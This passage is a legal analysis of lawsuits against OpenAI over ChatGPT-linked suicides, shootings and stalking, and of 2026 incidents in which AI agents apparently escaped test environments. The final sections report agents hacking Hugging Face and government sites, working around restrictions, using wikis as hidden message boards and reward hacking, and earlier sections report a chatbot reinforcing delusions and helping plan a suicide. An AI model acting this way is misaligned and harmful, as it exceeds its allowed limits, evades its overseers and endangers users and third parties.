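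A complaint puts OpenAI on notice from the date the company receives it, which will matter to anyone harmed later. But a long list of lawsuits does not by itself prove a pattern of failures, because news of one case prompts others and each complaint is only an allegation.

### From a pattern to a breach

To prove breach from a pattern of failures, a plaintiff must show that OpenAI had notice of the pattern before the injury and failed to take a reasonable precaution.

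OpenAI's own figures make it easy to show that suicidal people use ChatGPT. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. OpenAI had claimed more than 700 million weekly users that August, so the estimate amounts to more than a million people a week. OpenAI can hardly argue that the risk to these users is remote.

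But the figure counts people in distress whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. An estimate that the Raines quote from Altman has the same limitation. He said in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died, a number he reached by assuming that a tenth of the people who die by suicide worldwide used ChatGPT. Some would have died whatever it told them, and it may have helped other people stay alive.

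Test results are more useful to a plaintiff because they measure how ChatGPT responds. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and then updated its default model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses about suicide that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77 to 91 percent. In difficult test cases, clinicians found 52 percent fewer problematic answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

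The remaining 9 percent comes from test cases that are harder than typical conversations, so multiplying it by a million users would be a mistake. The improvement is still good evidence that GPT-4o could have done better. OpenAI would reply that the update used a newer model and methods that did not exist when Adam was using ChatGPT. That reply is persuasive about the model's training, but less so about consulting experts or testing long conversations, which the company could have done in 2024.

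The Raines quote OpenAI as conceding that GPT-4o gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company was explaining an update that it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, and withdrew within days. The admission is therefore only indirect evidence about the version he used. It would help someone harmed that summer much more, because by then OpenAI knew that a model trained to please users could end up agreeing with almost anything.

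After the Raines sued, OpenAI added several safeguards:

- It began sending some conversations with people in acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, as described in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).
- It introduced parental controls in September 2025, which can notify parents about a teenager's safety.
- It developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and announced a feature for alerting an adult user's chosen contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).
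- It later built "safety summaries", which OpenAI says help ChatGPT recognise signs of harmful intent across separate conversations.

California's Evidence Code, like the federal rule, stops plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this ban does not apply to strict liability. The Raines have pleaded both negligence and strict liability, so their jury might be allowed to consider the later parental controls only on the strict liability claim.

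Under Hand's test, the plaintiff must also show that the precaution was worth its burden. National Law Review notes that this could be difficult for AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another, so a plaintiff cannot point to a faulty line of code as Grimshaw's experts pointed to a bolt. But several precautions the Raines want do not require understanding the model. Ordinary software can count flagged messages and end a chat or notify a parent. The Raines add that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

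The safeguards would cost OpenAI relatively little, but they could harm some users. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide may leave some people with nobody to talk to, and alerting a violent parent could put a teenager in danger. These risks weigh against ending every such conversation, but much less against a rule that applies only after hundreds of flagged messages, or one that stops ChatGPT from helping a user plan suicide but lets the conversation continue.

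### Whether suicide breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own decision, so they did not consider an earlier wrong to be the legal cause of the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision lost his sanity and killed himself eight months later. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the railroad's negligence was not the legal cause of his death, because nobody would expect a train accident to lead to suicide.

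California has kept part of this rule. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court said a negligent defendant is liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have stopped, the suicide breaks the chain of causation and the negligent defendant is not liable. But the court said a defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person could have resisted.

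The rule for negligence, applied literally, would be a serious obstacle for the Raines. Their best evidence of breach is that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his suicide over several weeks, but OpenAI could use the same planning to argue that he was still in control of his actions. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, says the new evidence about the Model Spec changes the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. That may help them win punitive damages, but it probably doesn't bring them within the rule for intended distress, because OpenAI could have changed its rules deliberately without meaning to make anyone suffer.

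The family's better argument is that, under general negligence law, an intervening act does not normally break the chain of causation when it is the very danger the defendant had to guard against. This is why a hospital can be liable for leaving a suicidal patient unwatched. The suicide in *Scheffer* was a surprise, whereas OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide and built software to detect them.

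OpenAI would answer that it is not a hospital and so had no duty to prevent Adam's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued pastors who had counselled their 24-year-old son before he took his own life. California's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to prevent his suicide, and that knowing about the danger was not enough to create one. This is a strong precedent against the claim that OpenAI should have rescued Adam by alerting his parents. It helps OpenAI much less against the claim that ChatGPT made him more likely to die, because a company must take care that its product does not cause injury.

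Massachusetts has also set a precedent for treating words as a cause of suicide. In 2017, a judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide after he had changed his mind. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, although criminal law generally requires a closer causal link than negligence does. Carter was a person who knew what she was urging him to do, so the case is a better guide to causation than to OpenAI's state of mind.

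The Raines would then have to prove that ChatGPT helped cause Adam's death. Their complaint calls it a "substantial factor," the test that Kaley's jury applied to Instagram. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, like Kaley's difficult childhood, do not defeat the claim, but they make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. Studies of other users could show whether long conversations with a chatbot raise the risk of suicide in general, but not whether they did so for Adam.

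The transcripts may provide better evidence than families usually have. In one exchange the Raines quote, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the full record supports that account, jurors could conclude that he still wanted someone to intervene and that the chatbot's reply made that less likely. OpenAI would point to his statements that he had already asked people for help and they had ignored him.

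In their failure-to-warn claim, the Raines argue, much as Kaley's mother did, that they would have monitored or prevented their son's use of ChatGPT if they had been warned about its weaknesses.

Some of the plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding, including Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing over harm to themselves, so the rule about suicide does not block their claims. Plaintiffs who blame ChatGPT for reinforcing delusions still need evidence that it caused or worsened the delusions, and that their illness would have taken a different course without it.

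## ChatGPT users flagged as dangerous to others

The families in the suicide cases mostly argue that OpenAI knew ChatGPT responded badly to a certain kind of user. Other plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knew a particular user was a danger to somebody else. If they are right, they have strong evidence of notice. But American law normally imposes no duty to control another person's conduct, even on someone who knows that person is dangerous, so these plaintiffs need an exception to that rule or a reason it does not apply.

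### A therapist's duty to strangers

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him. They let him go after he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her about two months after telling the therapist.

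Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to other people. Therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. California put the rule into a statute in 1985, and therapists there can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that have no such rule.

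The same court soon set a limit in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because he had not threatened any particular child. This limit is a problem for victims of mass shootings, because attackers rarely name them in advance. A threat against a school falls somewhere between a threat to a named person and a threat to the general public, since one phone call can reach the school or the local police.

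### Whether a chatbot company is like a therapist

Lior supports a narrow duty to warn for AI companies. She thinks it would conflict less with their other obligations than it does with therapists', because AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality. Users' interest in privacy weakens this argument, whether or not the law protects that interest well. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and legal troubles partly because they assume that nobody is reading. Lior acknowledges that a broad duty could encourage companies to monitor their users and give governments access to what they find.

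Violence is also hard to predict, even for trained therapists, and a content reviewer at a technology company has less training and has never met the user. The number of users makes the problem much worse. Suppose, as an illustration, that one in a million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in August 2025 was planning a serious attack. Suppose also that OpenAI's software flagged 99 percent of those people and one in a thousand of everyone else. It would find 693 of the 700 attackers, but it would also flag about 700,000 other people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. If OpenAI reported every flag, the police would spend most of their time on people who weren't planning an attack, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

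Human review could greatly improve those odds. If reviewers kept all the real cases and dismissed 99.9 percent of the false ones, about half of the remaining cases would be real. Reviewers are unlikely to be that accurate, but the example shows that false alarms are a much stronger argument against a duty to report flags than against a duty to act on what reviewers conclude.

If a duty depends on human review, companies have a reason to review less. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness as a way to avoid liability. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son's suicide, and that Google never restricted the account. A court could treat those flags as constructive notice. However, under *Tarasoff*, courts use professional standards to judge what a therapist should have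 noticed, and content reviewers have no comparable standards.

Plaintiffs do not need *Tarasoff* if the company helped create the danger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that a special relationship is required only when the defendant did not contribute to the risk. A plaintiff who can show that ChatGPT made a user more violent, or helped with the attack, can rely on the ordinary duty of care. Most of these complaints therefore accuse OpenAI of both staying silent and selling a defective product.

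### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. One of the lawsuits later filed against OpenAI says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Staff reviewed her conversations, and OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

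On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were hurt.

OpenAI admits that it banned the user's account, that she opened a second one, and that it did not call the police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and wanted to contact the Canadian authorities. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's leaders overruled them.

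If that is true, the evidence of notice is much stronger than in the Raine case, where only software is known to have recorded the warning signs. It would also help the plaintiffs win punitive damages, since senior people would have made the decision. But a disagreement among staff does not prove that the managers were careless, because they may have read the same messages and honestly judged the risk to be lower.

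### The threshold for calling the police

OpenAI says it did not report Van Rootselaar because her conversations did not meet its threshold for referral, which Lior describes as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI published a similar policy in August 2025, two months after the ban. Under that policy, as quoted in *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint about a different shooting, the company "may" refer a case to law enforcement if reviewers find an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

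A company can reasonably require an imminent threat before it reports a user, because the rule reduces false alarms and protects users who write about violence without planning any. But Poddar waited two months before he attacked, so a therapist who applied the same threshold strictly might not have warned anyone about him either. Van Rootselaar waited about eight months. A delay makes an attack harder to predict, but it gives the police more time to prevent it.

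Neither OpenAI's threshold nor industry custom settles what reasonable care required. Under Hand's test, the burden of reporting her included the burden of reporting every user who looked about as dangerous, and the harm that police visits would do to those who were harmless. OpenAI's records should show how many such users there were. If its reviewers recommended a few referrals a month, the burden was small, but if they recommended a thousand a day, OpenAI's threshold would be much easier to defend.

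OpenAI had already banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT, so even without calling the police, it had a reason to check whether she had opened a second account. Checking would have raised fewer privacy concerns than a police report, and it might have shown reviewers whether her plans were becoming more definite. A jury could find OpenAI careless for enforcing the ban badly even if the decision not to call the police was reasonable.

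Altman wrote to the town in April 2026 that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted law enforcement. His letter is weak evidence of negligence because he wrote it knowing what had happened.

The plaintiffs must also prove that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting. The police in *Tarasoff* did receive a warning, and they released Poddar. Canadian officers might have interviewed Van Rootselaar and found no grounds to detain her, or they might have removed any guns from the house. Causation will depend as much on what local police already knew about her and what powers they had as on anything OpenAI wrote.

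### Forty-one lawsuits and no ruling on duty

Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. One complaint, filed for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old severely injured in the attack, alleges that GPT-4o was built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". Thirty more plaintiffs, many of them witnesses, sued in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said they sued because OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The provincial government and the school district have also sued, and by November there were 41 suits.

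OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. It said in its motions that the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This suggests that OpenAI may blame some of those institutions at trial. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They also said that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families might recover little more than the cost of a funeral.

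In October Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued that OpenAI had a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* because some users, including Van Rootselaar, treated ChatGPT as a kind of therapist. On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It said it had no duty to warn the police, and that *Tarasoff* did not apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT was a licensed psychotherapist.

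That reply is too narrow. The court decided *Tarasoff* on general principles about special relationships, nine years before California had a statute on the subject, and it has since applied those principles outside medicine. In 2018 it held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class, after a student with known delusions stabbed a classmate at the University of California, Los Angeles. But that case depended on the university's relationship with the victim. OpenAI had no relationship with the people in the school, so Stacey has to rely on OpenAI's relationship with the attacker. A therapist can start the process of having a patient confined, while OpenAI could only close the attacker's account, so it had much less control over what she did.

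OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. If a judge agrees, the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar could fail. The argument is weak against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns what the company did with information it already had.

The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled on 3 December on whether the chat logs should stay secret. She ordered the release of most of them on 8 December, but held back conversations about weapons and explosives for now. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she also found OpenAI had not shown that a federal law restricting the disclosure of electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. The order does not address whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone,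 a question still open in early December.

The logs should help test both sides' accounts. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer and had advised her on how to get round its safeguards. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs will depend much less on *Tarasoff*, because they will have evidence that the product contributed to the danger. Only the messages she wrote before the ban can show what the reviewers knew in June 2025, but later ones could show what OpenAI would have found by looking for her second account.

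### A stalker's account, closed and reopened

A woman in San Francisco says she personally warned OpenAI about a dangerous user. Her complaint, *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), concerns a former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. GPT-4o allegedly encouraged both beliefs and rated him "level 10 in sanity". After she left him, the model produced dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and her 26 percent. She says he sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

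In August 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. A member of the safety team looked at the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored it. The account allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was stalking. In November Doe reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to act but, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but when she sued in April, he was due for release because of a procedural failure.

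Doe had not seen his chat logs when she filed the complaint. She based it on reports he had sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and emails to OpenAI that he had copied to her. The reviewer may have restored the account for a reason those emails do not mention.

Her lawyers asked for an emergency order in *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026). They wanted OpenAI to:

- keep him off ChatGPT and its other products, and make sure that he had no new accounts
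- tell Doe if he tried to get back in
- warn other potential victims named in his chats, and the police, if it had reason to think he was a threat
- preserve his chat logs and give her a copy

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs within four days. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first told of the situation. That date is hard to reconcile with the reply OpenAI allegedly sent Doe in November, unless OpenAI was referring to his release.

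Kahn's order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. A judge can readily grant such an order when one side may be in physical danger and the other only has to keep an account closed.

Doe's case is stronger on duty than the Tumbler Ridge cases. She was an identifiable victim, and OpenAI knew who she was because she had written to it. She also claims negligent entrustment, under which someone who supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know is likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver, can be liable for the result. OpenAI could object that a chatbot account is not much like a car. But the company itself reopened a closed account, so it cannot easily describe the claim as a demand that it rescue a stranger.

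Doe's claim that OpenAI should have warned her is less useful. By November she already knew he was stalking her, although a warning about what was in his chats might have shown her how dangerous he had become. Keeping his account closed would have been the better precaution. He could have moved to another chatbot, but Doe can argue that ChatGPT already had his history and had been writing the reports he used against her.

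### What OpenAI knew about paranoid users

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. A lawsuit over Adams's death is among the coordinated cases in California's state courts, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*.

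Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal case in April 2026 partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between harm to the user and harm to others, the Daily Journal reports. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT handled suicidal users badly without knowing that it could turn a paranoid user against his mother. The reverse is also possible, so one estate could win while the other loses.

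Seeborg did not decide what OpenAI knew or owed. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, lists the ruling on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which could suggest that the claims had passed a legal test.

The complaints allege that ChatGPT failed to trigger safeguards, not that reviewers read Soelberg's chats and did nothing. His case therefore depends on what OpenAI knew about users like him. OpenAI had some notice of the general problem from the overly agreeable update it withdrew that spring, but earlier warnings about delusions involving other people would be stronger evidence.

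Causation is likely to be the harder issue. Ayanian predicts this for such negligence claims in general in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. According to his estate's lawyers, Soelberg's mental health had been declining since 2018, so it is harder to know how much ChatGPT contributed.

### Florida and the criminal law

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Elizabeth Mall, an injured bystander, alleges that ChatGPT had discussed mass shootings with the gunman, explained how his weapons worked and told him when the student union was busy. She accuses OpenAI of failing to flag or report the conversations, so she is claiming that the company should have known about him rather than that it did know. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT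 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced in April 2026 that his office would subpoena OpenAI over the shooting, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. He has also said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". No charges against OpenAI or its staff over the shooting had been reported by early December.

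Uthmeier's comparison leaves out the mental state that a murder charge requires. Florida treats someone who helps with a crime as having committed it only if they intended the crime to happen. A shop assistant who explains how a rifle works is not a murderer unless he means to help with a killing. ChatGPT cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intention, and probably no one there had heard of the gunman.

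Manslaughter is more plausible because Florida allows a conviction for "culpable negligence". The appeal court borrowed this standard in *Banner*, the Autopilot case, where the estate could not meet it even in a civil claim. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that its conduct was likely to kill or seriously injure someone. OpenAI could also argue that the gunman made his own decision to kill and could have found most of the information he asked for elsewhere.

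Prosecutors would have a stronger case over the Florida shooting if they had evidence that, before April 2025, OpenAI had repeatedly seen ChatGPT help people plan attacks and had rejected a practical safeguard. The Tumbler Ridge flag can't supply that evidence because it came two months after the shooting. A Canadian prosecutor considering criminal negligence over Tumbler Ridge would have clearer evidence that OpenAI was on notice, but would still have to identify a legal duty that OpenAI breached.

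On 1 June 2026 Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, becoming the first state to sue the company. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, without warning that it could be dangerous. This is easier to prove than manslaughter, partly because the standard of proof is lower. But running the company does not by itself make Altman personally liable, so the state will need evidence that he took part in the alleged conduct.

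In September Uthmeier said he would push for criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to The News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The proposal suggests he sees a gap in current law. If a product can legally "abet" a crime, prosecutors may no longer need to find an employee who meant to help. But a new law could not apply to the 2025 shooting.

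The effect of the new offence would depend largely on what fault it required. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes help a criminal however carefully its maker designs it, so an offence without a fault requirement would punish companies largely for being popular. Legislators could instead make it a crime to ignore a defined kind of warning. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, favours mandatory reporting laws. Prosecutors could enforce such a law much as they enforced the pipeline rules against PG&E, without proving that anyone foresaw a particular death. The legislature would first have to decide how dangerous a user must look before a company has to call the police, the same judgment OpenAI's staff faced in June 2025.

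## AI agents that escaped their tests

In the ChatGPT cases, people hurt themselves or others after talking to the product, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models did the damage directly. OpenAI was running the models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision, to test how well they could hack. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's limits without anyone telling it to.

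California has since sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, but not for negligence. Hugging Face, which has the most obvious negligence claim, has no plans to sue.

### What OpenAI saw before the attack

OpenAI had more than six weeks of warning before the Hugging Face breach. The company saw models leaving the test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and that the people on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents caused an outage in an internal system, according to OpenAI's later technical report.

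The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into other companies' systems and part of OpenAI's own. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack. By the end of the month, it had found more victims than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

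OpenAI announced stronger safeguards on 19 August, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). It also paused some work on new models. A week later it published its technical report, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) linked to a separate investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI acknowledged in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but added that it was judging with hindsight. It also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, models earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment instead of doing the task as intended.

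### More incidents at more companies

On 5 September, after a news report about a German site, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had known for weeks. Researchers then found traces of agents on twelve more websites. Fortune (2026) reported that these agents had not escaped from a test, because OpenAI had allowed them to use the web.

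Four more cases became public later that month. Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, summarises a *New York Times* report that agents doing ordinary data-gathering had tried to get into government and university systems in May and June:

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | Apparently failed |
| 28 May | Data USA, a public data site | Apparently failed |
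| 18 June | Australia's Medicare statistics service | Obtained some non-public files |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Obtained no private information, officials say |

Australia's government did not hear about the June breach for almost three months. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and said it should have notified the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Three days later, it disclosed a breach at another Australian agency (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*). Outside researchers also suspect that OpenAI's agents attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). If the researchers are right, the agents were still attacking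 outsiders well after OpenAI had promised to improve.

Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three companies since April, and that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a test. Meta blamed Irregular, an outside testing firm, for accidentally giving the model internet access. Willison's *5th August 2026* (2026) reports that Irregular made a similar mistake with an OpenAI model, which attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

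On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension came at least six weeks after Anthropic first disclosed that its models were hacking real systems.

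### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own policies. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

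According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is weak evidence of notice unless we know when OpenAI learned of the cases. If its staff knew of fifty by June, the July attack should hardly have surprised them. But if they found most of the cases by searching old records in August, the number is at most evidence of what OpenAI could have learned earlier. The severity of each case also matters, since a company learns much less from an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page than from one that broke into a server.

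Bonta could have described this conduct as negligence, but a negligence claim compensates someone for harm they have suffered. The claim for Hugging Face's losses belongs to Hugging Face, and California mainly wants to change how OpenAI tests its next models. The two claims in the complaint let a state seek that change without proving that carelessness caused it a particular loss.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people its tests were under strict control and constant oversight. This claim is the easier of the two to prove because the state can compare those assurances with OpenAI's own account of what happened in May and June. OpenAI's best defence may be that some of its assurances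 were too vague to be false.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counts misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one on advertising, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

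### Whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. A factory that pollutes a town's river is a typical example. A public official can ask a court to stop the nuisance without waiting for everyone downstream to fall ill. To decide whether an interference is unreasonable, courts weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, much as they do under Hand's test for negligence.

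States have had mixed success in applying the old doctrine of nuisance to modern industries. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products.

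OpenAI is more like the factory than the opioid manufacturer in one respect, because its own activity allegedly reached other people's property. But a nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and the known victims are a limited number of organisations. To meet that requirement, the California Attorney General argues that a future incident could affect almost anything connected to the internet, which a judge might find too speculative. OpenAI can also argue that testing dangerous capabilities is useful because it shows which models need stronger safeguards.

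OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Sharing a problem with other labs is a weak defence if they all neglected the same precaution, as the tug owners did in *The T.J. Hooper*. OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December.

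### Two attempts to stop new models

Four advocacy groups want a court to go much further than California does. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups accuse five developers of building systems that those developers can neither understand nor control. Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked in September for a halt to OpenAI's development of new models.

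| | California | Advocacy groups | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | OpenAI and Sam Altman |
| Legal basis | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Unfair competition | Mainly deceptive marketing |
| Aim | Safer testing, penalties and repayment | A halt to advanced AI development | A halt to new OpenAI models |
| Status in early December 2026 | Filed on 16 November | Dated 12 November and reportedly filed that day | Pending since June, with no halt by mid-November |

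*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives the filing date of the groups' suit, but the copy on their lawyers' website has no case number.

Unlike California, the groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Private claimants have faced this requirement since 2004. The state's Supreme Court made it easier for advocacy groups to meet in 2023, when it held that a doctors' association could sue because it had diverted staff time to fight an insurer's policy. The groups would have to show that they spent resources responding to the developers' conduct, apart from the cost of preparing the lawsuit.

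Their evidence of what the companies knew is also different. They quote Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance of a very bad outcome at about 25 percent. These statements show that the executives took catastrophic risks seriously, but unlike the alert on 27 June, they don't identify a particular failure that a particular precaution would prevent. The complaint also lists real incidents, including a false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police and the attempt on the University of New Mexico. These incidents support an order for better containment much more clearly than an order to stop development.

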